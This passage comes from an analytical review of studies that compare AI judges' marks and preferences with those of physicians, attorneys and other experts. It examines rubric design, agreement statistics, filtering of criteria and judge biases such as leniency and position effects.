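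That second comparison is unfair to the judges because the adjudicators started from the physicians' own marks. About half the marks were "met", so macro-F1 is close to raw agreement here, and the physicians' scores correspond to error rates of about 14.2% and 10.2%. These add up to 24.4%, which is also how often the two physicians disagreed. They were therefore almost never both counted as wrong, so the adjudicators must have almost always kept a mark on which both agreed.

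The figures do allow an estimate of the fair comparison, between a judge and one physician's raw marks. When the physicians disagree, any mark that the judge gives matches one of them and not the other, so its average agreement with them is 50%. When they agree, the judge matches both or neither. If the best judge was equally accurate on disputed and undisputed criteria, its average agreement with a physician was

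$$0.756 \times 0.851 + 0.244 \times 0.5 \approx 0.765$$

against 0.756 between the physicians. For the weakest judge the result is 0.72. Judges probably make more of their errors on disputed criteria, in which case both estimates are too low. The judges were roughly as good as a physician, then, and the apparent lead of up to ten points came mostly from the reference standard.

All nine judges also scored cases lower than the adjudicated marks, by 0.05 to 0.22 per case on a scale where a full score is 1. The top judge was a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It did slightly worse with reasoning on.

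### Two benchmarks in China and online

The largest comparison is in *ClinConsensus*. Two groups of physicians each marked 11 chatbots' answers to 250 cases on 30 criteria per answer, for 82,500 marks per group. The first group had 90 members, including 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45 members, nearly all fully trained. Agreement between the two groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772. As judges, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 with the two groups, and Qwen3-8B, a small model without special training for the task, averaged 0.777.

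GPT-5.1 therefore came within about a point of the physicians' agreement with each other, but it was stricter. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% for the first group and 54.3% for the second. Those shares and the macro-F1 values together imply that on about 18% of all criteria, GPT-5.1 gave a fail where the first group gave a pass, and that the reverse happened on only about 4%. The two groups of physicians disagreed much more evenly, at roughly 13% one way and 10% the other. Replacing one group with the other would move scores by about three points, while replacing either with GPT-5.1 would lower them by 14 to 17 points.

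Training on physicians' marks raised Qwen3-8B to 0.826, higher than the two groups' agreement with each other. The researchers trained it on marks for 12 chatbots' answers and tested it on answers from 11 others. They split the data by chatbot, not by case, so the training data probably included physicians' marks on the same criteria. The gain might be smaller for a new case with a new rubric.

All three judges agreed more with the group of mostly residents than with the senior group (0.779 versus 0.738 for GPT-5.1). The judges may interpret criteria more as junior doctors do, but the senior group was also slightly more lenient, which by itself lowered its agreement with a strict judge.

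Agreement among the physicians varied by chatbot. It was 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's answers, but only 0.715 for Claude Opus 4.6's and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's. The paper attributes the low values to answers that were plausible overall but only implied an emergency threshold, a drug restriction or a follow-up plan. However, different physicians marked different chatbots' answers, so some of the variation may reflect differences between the physicians.

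In one study, the judge agreed with physicians clearly less than they agreed with each other. Yan and colleagues collected cases from online medical communities and had a small language model turn verified physicians' replies into criteria. Two physicians then marked chatbots' answers on 292 of these criteria. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.76, compared with 0.89 between the physicians. This gap is probably too large to be sampling error, even with only 50 cases, although two other physicians might have agreed less with each other.

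The judge's errors also had a large effect on its scores for whole cases, which had a correlation of only 0.54 with the physicians' scores. In the Japanese study, the best judge's case scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the adjudicated ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Yan and colleagues' rubrics have about six criteria per case, while the Japanese ones have about 13. With fewer criteria, a single wrong mark changes the score more, and there are fewer other errors to offset it.

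### Why the judge often matches the experts

The instructions for writing rubrics partly explain this. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts that each criterion should test one thing, be either true or false, and contain everything needed to mark it. A majority of readers should also agree on whether an answer satisfies it. They then used an automated check to look for criteria that broke these rules.

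One of their finance tasks is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without being forced to sell. The first criterion gives ten points for correctly defining the liquidity ratio and states the formula, high-quality liquid assets divided by the net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress. The expert who wrote the criterion needed to know bank regulation to decide that a good answer includes this definition and that no other criterion should be worth more points, but the judge only needs to read carefully to check whether the formula appears.

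In the fever example, too, the paediatrician needs her training to know that the baby must see a doctor the same day, while the judge only has to check whether the answer tells the parent this.

Grading instructions settle some of the remaining doubts about how to apply a criterion. Under HealthBench's official instructions, an answer needn't contain every example that a criterion lists after "such as" or "including", and "met" on a criterion with negative points means that the fault is present. Without the second rule, a judge might mark a criterion about bad advice as met simply because the answer was good.

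In the medical studies, small models marked at least as well as larger ones. In *ClinConsensus*, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with physicians slightly more than GPT-5.1 did. In the Japanese study, a model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card, did as well as much larger commercial models. This suggests that marking mostly takes careful reading, since the larger models would presumably have had an advantage if it depended on medical knowledge.

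The type of criterion matters too, though the evidence is weaker. Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times on the same reports. Its verdicts differed between runs on 6.9% of the criteria about following instructions and 10.0% of those about insight. Lower consistency on insight is expected, but the difference is small, and a perfectly consistent judge can still disagree with an expert.

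Another reason for parity is that experts make mistakes. The budget for the Japanese study allowed each physician 15 minutes per case to read the conversation, check about 13 criteria for errors and mark a chatbot's answer on all of them. A tired or hurried expert can overlook a sentence that a colleague notices, and their marks then differ.

A judge that overlooks less can agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert gives the right mark on 90% of criteria, the judge does so on 94%, and all their errors are independent. Two experts then agree in 82% of cases, and the judge agrees with an expert in

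$$0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.1 \times 0.06 \approx 0.85$$

These are close to the percentages that Luan and colleagues reported. More thorough reading of a long report could therefore explain their result, even if the models know no more about finance than the analysts.

Judges are not perfectly consistent either. When Hisada and colleagues ran their best judge three times, any two runs gave the same mark on 92% to 94% of the criteria. A developer could cheaply remove some of these inconsistencies by running the judge several times and taking a majority vote, but doing the same with experts would multiply the cost.

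Whether a judge matches the experts also depends on how well the experts agree with each other, and that varies more than the judge's performance. GPT-4.1 was the judge in three of the studies. Its macro-F1 with experts was 0.71 on HealthBench, 0.76 in Yan and colleagues' study and 0.80 in law and finance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.68, 0.89 and 0.81, respectively. GPT-4.1 therefore looked better than a physician on HealthBench and worse than one in Yan and colleagues' study, even though its own score was higher in the second study. A developer who reads only that a judge "reached human-level agreement" can't tell whether the judge agreed closely with the experts or the experts often disagreed with each other.

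### Criteria that disappear before the test

The rule that a majority of readers should agree on a criterion also limits what a rubric can contain. A lawyer may care most about whether the advice to settle a case is wise. For the rubric, she has to break that judgment into statements that most readers would mark the same way, such as whether the answer compares the likely damages with the cost of a trial. Anything that can't be broken down this way is left out of the rubric and isn't counted in the agreement figure. A high figure therefore partly reflects how well the rubric's writers followed the rule.

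Luan and colleagues went further and removed criteria after seeing how the judges marked them. They began with 14,450 criteria and kept a criterion only if all three models agreed on its mark for each of the ten reports on that question. Only 3,687 (25.5%) passed. The team then dropped 1,087 that didn't separate the products, almost all because every product met them, which left 2,600.

Most of the rejected criteria were not necessarily badly written. In the sample that the analysts also marked, the models were unanimous on about 85% of the items. If each report independently had that chance of a unanimous mark, only 19% of criteria would get unanimous marks on all ten reports. An otherwise usable criterion can be rejected because one of the ten reports satisfies it only partly, and that may be the report on which an expert's opinion would be most useful.

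The filter relied only on agreement among the models, which did not always match agreement among the analysts. The analysts were divided on 17% of the items on which the models were unanimous. They were unanimous on 40% of the items that divided the models, so the filter also discards some criteria that experts find clear. The team accepts this loss in exchange for a smaller and more reliable set.

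The team measured the kappa of 0.694 during validation, before filtering the full set, so the filter didn't inflate it. Agreement on the surviving criteria would be higher, because the filter is designed to remove disagreement. Developers can inflate agreement in this way whenever they discard criteria that raters marked differently and then measure agreement on the rest.

Selection can also make a test harder. ClinConsensus had physicians mark answers from three earlier chatbots and removed the cases in which those answers met more than half of the criteria. This left fewer cases in which a judge could do well by marking nearly everything as met.

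### When everyone marks a faulty rubric correctly

A judge can agree with experts on every criterion and the score can still be wrong, because the criteria themselves can be flawed. Hisada and colleagues found flawed criteria when they prepared HealthBench for Japan, and more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control had been in the original rubrics. Under one rubric, an answer lost eight points for telling the user what to do while waiting for emergency services, which is good advice. Under another, about a woman taking an antidepressant for postpartum depression, an answer gained seven points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose but lost ten for recommending such changes without first consulting her psychiatrist.

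Developers ask experts to review the criteria, and the experts approve most of them. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria in the review by Akyürek and colleagues. In the Japanese study, both reviewers approved 93.6% without changes, and the two physicians who worked with Yan and colleagues approved 96% and 91%. Reviewers can judge whether each criterion on a finished list is correct and relevant, but they have more difficulty noticing that one is missing. High approval rates are therefore weak evidence that a rubric is complete.

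The physicians who supplied the marks in the Japanese study were also revising the rubric in the same sitting. This presumably helped them understand each criterion, but they were not an independent panel applying a finished rubric. Hisada and colleagues add that checking a judge against a rubric cannot show whether the judge would detect an error that the rubric's writers hadn't foreseen.

Physicians' own answers give the clearest sign that a rubric may differ from what experts value. To set a threshold for the main score in ClinConsensus, hospital physicians answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians marked the answers. These answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. When physicians marked the 11 chatbots' answers on 250 cases, they judged that 51% to 54% of the criteria were met. The two results are only roughly comparable because the cases were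 not the same, but the difference is large.

This could mean that the chatbots gave better answers than busy doctors did, or that the rubrics reward thoroughness a doctor would consider unnecessary. Some criteria cover general matters such as communication, disclaimers and safety notices. In GPT-5.1's grading, the chatbots met 60% of the criteria that recur across many cases but only 39% of those about the clinical content of the particular case. Every criterion counts equally, so a missing disclaimer lowers the score as much as a missing emergency warning. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to ask physicians which answers they would rather give to a patient.

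## Studies that compare overall verdicts on whole answers

Researchers have to ask experts for a verdict on the whole answer to find out which answers they would choose. An expert giving an overall verdict can penalise a fault that no rubric lists and decide how much a missing warning matters compared with a clear explanation. An AI judge that matches this verdict reproduces more of the expert's judgment than one that only matches the expert's marks on single criteria.

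AI judges roughly match experts on single criteria, but in most studies of overall verdicts they agreed with an expert less often than a second expert did. Some of these judges had no rubric, though, and most of the samples are small.

### Choosing the better answer without a rubric

In the broadest test, GDPval's experts saw a model's work beside a professional's and either preferred one or called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader, which they built on GPT-5, to make the same comparison in the experts' style. GDPval had not yet added its official rubric score. The team measured agreement on each comparison as

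$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |H - A|$$

where $H$ is an expert's verdict and $A$ is the grader's. Each is 1 for the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, so a tie set against a clear preference counts as half an agreement. On average, the grader's agreement with an expert was 65.7%, and two experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

Both figures compare one individual verdict with another, so the grader didn't benefit from being compared with a less noisy majority label. But a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% under this formula. If we measure agreement from 50% instead of zero, the grader's agreement with the experts was about three quarters of the experts' agreement with each other.

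The experts' own agreement is modest partly because an overall preference involves trade-offs. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Two accountants could notice the same wrong total and attractive layout and still prefer different spreadsheets. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes named itself in its work and other models had recognisable styles.

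The grader agreed less with experts when judging OpenAI's more capable models. Experts also agreed less with each other about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's, but the grader came closest to matching the experts' agreement with each other on other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that language models favour their own answers. A developer who uses its own model to compare its own products would therefore be using the grader where it agrees least with experts. The 65.7% figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't handle because they required, for example, internet access or programming languages other than Python.

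The gap was larger in an older study of health advice. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs without an expert's rubric. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

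Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement by four percentage points in both fields, or one question out of 25. The overall figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers combined the specialists' choices into a single verdict per question before comparing them with GPT-4's.

If so, the gap between GPT-4 and the dietitians is probably larger than 11 points, because a specialist usually agrees with the group's majority more often than with a single colleague. If every question divided the dietitians to the same degree, 75% agreement between pairs would mean that about 85% of them sided with the majority. If they were unanimous on half the questions and evenly split on the other half, the average would be 75%. A dietitian would therefore match a large group's majority between 75% and 85% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

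Even so, with only 25 questions, the margin of error around 64% is about 19 points, so the result is compatible with both specialist-level agreement and chance.

Each question also came with two narrower comparisons, such as which answer was more accurate or more personalised. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the specialists on these.

| Type of question | Dietetics | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health | Mental health, expert persona |
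|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational value | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Each percentage is based on only about ten comparisons, so the drop from 70% to 40% on clarity is a difference of about three verdicts. The five types rank differently in the two fields.

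The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Dietitians rejected answers that made misleading claims about carbohydrates or failed to warn a person with diabetes about a ketogenic diet. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often did not mention such faults and repeated details that showed the answer had followed the instructions. GPT-4 also treated longer answers as clearer, whereas the specialists often preferred short answers that would not overwhelm a client.

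Szymanski and colleagues suspected that training on lay people's preferences had shaped GPT-4's choices, and they asked ten lay people for each field to give overall verdicts. The lay people agreed with GPT-4 more when it had no expert persona, while the specialists agreed with it more when it had one. This result is consistent with the suspicion, but it can't show that training was the cause.

### Scoring clinical documents with a rubric

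A judge with a detailed rubric agreed much more closely with physicians. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested judges on summaries that language models had written from patients' records. Judges and physicians both used PDSQI-9, an instrument the same research group developed for such summaries. It covers nine attributes, including whether a summary is accurate, thorough, succinct and well organised. Eight have a five-point scale, and the ninth records whether the summary contains stigmatising language. The instrument is the same for every case, unlike a HealthBench rubric.

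Seven physicians scored 200 summaries, of which the team kept 40 for the final test. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which received the patient's notes, the summary, the scoring rubric and five worked examples. The team ran it seven times, and its median scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' medians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). Each evaluation took the model 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes.

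Taking the median of seven scores removes much of the noise on both sides, so the 0.818 figure doesn't show how well the judge agrees with a single physician and can't be compared directly with the agreement between two individuals. The figure also appears to combine all the attributes. If most summaries are easy to read but few are well synthesised, part of the correlation can come from the judge scoring readability higher than synthesis, even if it can't distinguish a good summary from a bad one.

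Croxford and colleagues also replaced one physician with the judge and found no significant change in the panel's reliability. This is a weak test, because a panel of seven contains 21 pairs of raters, and replacing one member changes only six of them. If each pair of physicians had an agreement of 0.60 and the judge's agreement with each physician was 0.50, the panel's average would fall only to 0.57.

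The median difference between the judge's and the physicians' scores was zero, but at least a quarter of the scores differed by a point or more in the same direction. Other judges made larger errors. GPT-4o gave one summary a 5 for synthesis, citing how well it integrated the information, but the physicians' median was 2. o3-mini also gave it a 2, on the grounds that it only loosely grouped separate statements. A panel of AI judges that discussed each summary did worse than o3-mini alone, at 0.768. In one case, two of its members quickly agreed on a 5 for organisation, while the physicians and o3-mini alone had both given a 3.

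On a different task, judging lists of a patient's active diagnoses, o3-mini's correlation fell to 0.710 across 31 summaries. It had a suitable rubric and an expert's reference list for this task too.

Results were much weaker for German clinical documents. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models as judges. A hospital can run such models on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. The models scored summaries of medical reports and nursing records, looked for errors in letters to cancer patients and compared discharge summaries in pairs. They worked from named criteria, and some prompts added detailed rules or examples.

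AI judges did worst when choosing between two summaries. Averaged over the criteria, Gwet's AC1 between judge and experts ranged from 0.20 to 0.50, while the experts' agreement with each other was above 0.6. Replacing the experts with an AI judge changed the winner in 41.7% of pairs, whereas choosing at random would change half. The judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices when the two summaries swapped places. These reversals favoured the model-written summary far more often than the human-written one.

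A hospital that used AC1 to choose a judge for error detection would have chosen the wrong one. Most judges had an AC1 of around 0.84. The judge that found 90% of the clinically harmful errors had the lowest AC1, 0.52, while another judge found only 13% of them. Because most passages contain no serious error, a judge can agree with the experts on nearly all of them and still miss the few errors that could hurt a patient.

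The German and English results come from different types of document and different judges, as well as different languages, so it's unclear which of these caused the results to differ. But they show that a correlation of 0.82 on one hospital task doesn't guarantee a similar correlation on another.

### Ranking notes that are all good

A rubric written for a single case can include details that a general instrument leaves out. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, collected such rubrics for Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recordings of medical visits into entries in a patient's record. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently chose the best and worst of three to five versions of the note. Each then wrote weighted criteria, typically five, for what a good note should contain.

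An LLM applied each rubric three times to the notes the clinician had judged best and worst. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. In the final set, the median gap between the two notes' scores was 83%. This gap can't show how often a rubric reproduces a clinician's verdict, because the researchers had excluded the rubrics that didn't.

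The number of rejected rubrics is more useful evidence. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed. The total may include drafts that clinicians later improved, and in some cases the best and worst notes did not really differ. Still, the LLM often did not reach the clinicians' verdict when it used their criteria, even on the easiest comparison. In a survey, the clinicians said treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what were the hardest things to turn into criteria.

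Shah and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the rubrics. OpenAI's o3 wrote one for each case for about two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. The researchers ranked ten notes per case under each rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median score of the notes | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
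| First four | 83% to 84% | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 94% to 95% | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, o3's rubric agreed with a clinician's rubric at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. But the same LLM applied every rubric and no clinician ranked the ten notes, so the figures compare sets of criteria, not people's verdicts. The agreement is also low. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

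Scores near the ceiling explain much of this. In the later versions, at least a quarter of the scores were a full 100%, and a rubric can't rank notes that all have full marks. Among the rest, small differences in what each clinician rewards decide the order. Suppose the true quality of the notes varies with a standard deviation of 20 points and each rubric adds its own independent variation of 10 points. The correlation between two rubrics' scores is then

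$$\frac{20^2}{20^2 + 10^2} = 0.80$$

If the notes improve until their quality varies by only 10 points, the correlation falls to 0.50, even though the rubrics are as good as before. For normally distributed scores, Kendall's tau would fall from about 0.59 to 0.33. In the study, the margins separating the notes shrank from 17–24 points to 8–9 points.

Agreement between clinicians' rubrics and o3's stayed level or rose slightly while the clinicians' agreement with each other fell. This may be because the remaining differences between good notes involved things that both kinds of rubric covered. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the chart. Shah and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model's rubrics improved, which seems less likely because o3 produced only one rubric per case, so apparently only the notes changed.

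Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employs several of the researchers. The rubrics cover only whether a note records the visit faithfully, so the results don't show whether a model can write criteria for good clinical decisions.

### Business cases and human-rights rulings

Studies in business and law compare so few verdicts that their percentages can mislead. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from business-school cases, which describe a company's situation and ask students what it should do. Language models turned the instructors' solutions into rubrics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each answer using both the rubric and the solution.

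To check the automated grades, three people with experience grading business cases each wrote their own rubric and scored the same ten answers before seeing the automated rubric or scores. This tests the whole process, including the choice of criteria, which can change the result as much as a wrong mark can. The automated scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the human scores, and 40% were within ten percentage points of them. Two human graders' scores were that close 46.7% of the time.

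With three graders and ten answers, there are 30 comparisons between the judge and a grader, and 30 between two graders. The percentages therefore correspond to 12 of 30 comparisons for the judge and 14 of 30 for the people. Even if all 30 were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation would run from about 0.2 to 0.75. The study is too small to show whether the judge is as good as a human grader or much worse.

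The study shows how much experienced graders can differ when each writes their own rubric. Their scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. After seeing the automated results, the graders called 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the automated score or considered it equivalent to their own. These approvals are weaker evidence than the blind scores because the graders had read the judge's reasoning, which may have persuaded them.

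The judge was also 6.4 points more lenient than the people on average. In a separate check, three different AI judges ranked the same three language models in the same order across 615 questions overall, but they agreed on the full ranking for only 35% of individual questions. The benchmark's overall ranking is therefore stable when the AI judge changes, but the grade for a single answer may be unreliable.

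In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied passages meant to explain why the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. For each of ten cases, two automated techniques and one legal expert each selected a set of passages from the facts, making 30 sets in total. Another expert judged whether each set supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to reach it. Three open-weight language models then judged the sets by the same two criteria, without a longer rubric.

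The highest Cohen's kappa was 0.40, for Llama 3.1 on sufficiency. Its confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, which ranges from almost no agreement to good agreement. The highest kappa on whether the passages supported the finding was 0.29, and Gemma 2 scored −0.23, which is below chance. Giving Llama examples of the expert's decisions lowered its agreement on both criteria.

These results look poor because the task should have been fairly easy. The techniques often selected fragments, such as dates and nouns without verbs, and the expert rejected most of these sets on both criteria. The human selections were whole passages and were sufficient far more often. A judge that accepted readable paragraphs and rejected fragments would presumably have agreed with the expert quite often.

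But the reference standard was one expert's opinion, and nobody measured how often a second expert would have agreed with it. A kappa of 0.40 could be close to how closely two lawyers would agree on this task, or far below it. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results don't show what current models can do.

### Differences between fields and between qualities

The table lists the studies in which experts gave their own scores or preferences. The studies use different measures, so only the last two columns within a row can be compared, and in some rows only roughly.

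| Study | Judge's instructions | Sample | Judge–expert | Expert–expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, professional work | No rubric | 208 tasks | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | No rubric | 25 pairs | 64% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | No rubric | 25 pairs | 60% | 72% |
| Croxford and colleagues, English summaries | General rubric | 40 summaries | ICC 0.82 | ICC 0.87, in an earlier study |
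| Pakull and colleagues, German discharge summaries | Named criteria | Pairs of summaries | AC1 0.20 to 0.50 | AC1 above 0.6 |
| Patel and colleagues, business | Rubric for each question | 10 answers | 40% within ten points | 46.7% within ten points |
| Namazov and colleagues, human rights | Two criteria | 30 sets of passages | Kappa −0.23 to 0.40 | Not measured |

Results within medicine range from near parity to little better than chance, and the business and law samples are too small to place those fields above or below it, so the studies don't show that judges are better at medicine than at business or law. GDPval covers many fields, but its headline agreement figure combines them. The table also can't show whether a rubric helps, because the studies with rubrics also used different judges and different kinds of work.

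Agreement differs somewhat more clearly between the qualities being judged. In the German nursing summaries, every judge had an agreement coefficient above 0.9 with the experts on whether a summary was comprehensible, organised and succinct. The coefficients were only 0.45 to 0.68 for accuracy and 0.51 to 0.71 for citing the source notes. A judge has to check the summary against the record to assess accuracy and citations, but can assess organisation from the summary alone. Some of the coefficients above 0.9 may be that high because nearly all the summaries were easy to read, which inflates Gwet's coefficients.

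*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* found a similar split in a much larger sample. It compared GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human raters on 1,423 published articles, using an instrument with six domains. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 depending on the domain, and was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and the evidence that a study's measurements were valid. The models scored validity evidence higher than people did and sampling lower, so correcting for a judge's general leniency would not remove both errors.

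Judges and experts also disagree about length, though not in every kind of document. On the German report summaries, the judges' largest and most consistent errors were in scoring succinctness, where their scores differed from the experts' median by 1.05 to 1.40 points on average. Pakull and colleagues found that the judges rated succinctness too highly, accepting summaries that clinicians thought were too long. This matches the preference for detail that Szymanski and colleagues saw in GPT-4 two years earlier.

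## Experiments that change the criteria or the way of judging

Some researchers have tested whether a rubric helps by keeping the answers the same and changing only what the judge reads or how it reports its verdict. If agreement with people then rises or falls, that change probably caused it.

### A specific question instead of general criteria

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) found the largest effect. The researchers wrote 273 conversations in which a chatbot's last answer must take account of something said earlier. In one, a user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, and the chatbot fails if it suggests one with nuts.

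A language model that read the whole conversation, the answer and general criteria for passing or failing agreed with experienced human raters on 37.3% of the answers. Agreement rose to 94.0% when the model read only the answer and a yes-or-no question that a person had written for that conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts.

Agreement of 37.3% is worse than guessing. The raters passed only about 23% of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them 77% of the time. To agree only 37.3% of the time, the judge must have passed more than half of the answers that the raters failed. Its Cohen's kappa was at most about 0.09, while the judge with the specific questions had a kappa of about 0.83.

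The specific question helps because its author has already identified the detail to check. GPT-4o, one of the judges, passed only about 13% of these tests as a chatbot, so as a judge it probably overlooked the same details as the chatbots it was grading. If the question asks about nuts, the judge no longer needs to remember the allergy. The paediatrician in the fever example could prevent the Nurofen mistake in the same way, by adding ibuprofen's brand names to the criterion.

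The 94% figure partly reflects the team's decision to leave out conversations whose yes-or-no question was too hard for current models. The raters were also not practitioners of a particular field, and questions such as whether a recipe contains nuts don't require professional training.

Criteria about professional work are harder for AI judges to apply, even when they are written for a single task. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a later benchmark of spoken conversations, also uses criteria written for each item. Across 1,712 marks, kappa with human graders was 0.87 for o4-mini and 0.81 for both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the legal and financial criteria of Akyürek and colleagues, the same three models had kappas of only 0.54 to 0.61. The answers and the graders also differed, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap.

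### Giving the judge a correct answer

A reference answer can also spare the judge from having to solve the problem while grading. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the maths questions where GPT-4 had accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials. When they told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before judging, it still failed in 6 trials, often because it copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the answers, and then gave it that solution as a reference, it failed in 3.

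Even with only twenty trials, the drop from 14 to 3 is too large to be chance. The result applies to problems the model can solve when nothing misleads it. If GPT-4 doesn't know that ibuprofen is unsuitable for a seven-week-old, its own reference answer will contain the same error, so a practitioner has to write the reference instead. On open-ended work, a judge given a single reference answer may also mark down a different answer that is just as good.

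Source documents can matter as much as reference answers. On seven public benchmarks, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied only what the judge could read. Changing this material made more difference than switching among three judges, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. About a tenth of the source material gave nearly all the benefit, so a developer may need to supply only the relevant passages.

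Another system used the judge's feedback to revise its answers. When the judge had not seen the material that the answers had to respect, the revisions made the answers worse on instruction following and question answering. On instruction following, the answers got worse with each round of revision.

### Rubric scores and preferences in legal work

A specific criterion or a reference answer helps only if it covers what experts value. *JudgmentBench* (2026), from Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey, compared rubric scores with pairwise preferences in legal work. The researchers chose 30 tasks from Harvey's collection of work typical of large American law firms, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. One task is to write a memo on how a merger affects employees' share awards, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric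 of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers at each of three intended levels of quality, so two attorneys rarely saw the same answer. They kept the task, documents and formatting rules the same but asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance.

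The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. For a rubric task, an attorney scored one answer from each level. For a preference task, the attorney compared the three answers in pairs and chose the better one each time, with no ties allowed. This gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

To rank the levels by rubric, the researchers averaged the scores at each level. To rank them by preference, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength $\theta$ so that

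$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a} + e^{\theta_b}}$$

The preference rankings matched the intended order more closely than the rubric rankings did. Spearman's coefficient, averaged over the 30 tasks, was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics, a difference of 0.758 (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021). Preferences put the "excellent" answers above the "intermediate" ones in 29 of the 30 tasks, while rubric scores did so in 17 (chance would give 15).

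GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini judged the same answers by both methods. They used the rubric for scoring but not for stating preferences.

| Method | Attorneys and intended order | GPT-5.4 and intended order | GPT-5.4 and attorneys | GPT-5.4-mini and attorneys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores | 0.150 | −0.250 | 0.200 | 0.242 |
| Preferences | 0.908 | 0.421 | 0.375 | 0.611 |

Both models agreed with the attorneys more closely on preferences than on rubric scores, and the smaller model agreed more closely than the larger one. But these averages are imprecise because each ranking has only three levels. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient for three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. If two raters ranked the levels at random, their average coefficient over 30 tasks would fall between −0.25 and 0.25 about 95% of the time. The attorneys' 0.150 is within that range, as are both models'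 agreements with the attorneys on rubric scores.

This doesn't mean the models misapplied the criteria, because a few marks can decide the order when scores are similar, as with the clinical notes that all scored close to full marks.

### Whether the rubrics failed

The intended order came from the prompt rather than from an expert's judgment of the answers. The prompt varied qualities such as depth and nuance, but the rubrics mostly reward particular content, so if all three answers contain that content, they should get similar scores. The attorneys' rubric averages came from about 17 scores per level on each task, so occasional careless marks should have largely cancelled out. The averages were still in nearly random order, which suggests that the rubrics barely measured the difference between the levels.

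GPT-5.4's rubric scores tended to reverse the order of the "excellent" and "good" answers. They put "excellent" above "good" in only 7 of 30 tasks, and random ranking would produce a result that low about 0.3% of the time. Perhaps the "excellent" answers spent more space on exceptions and less on the facts that the rubrics listed. The rubrics also deduct points for irrelevant material, and a judge may have counted some of the discussion of exceptions as irrelevant.

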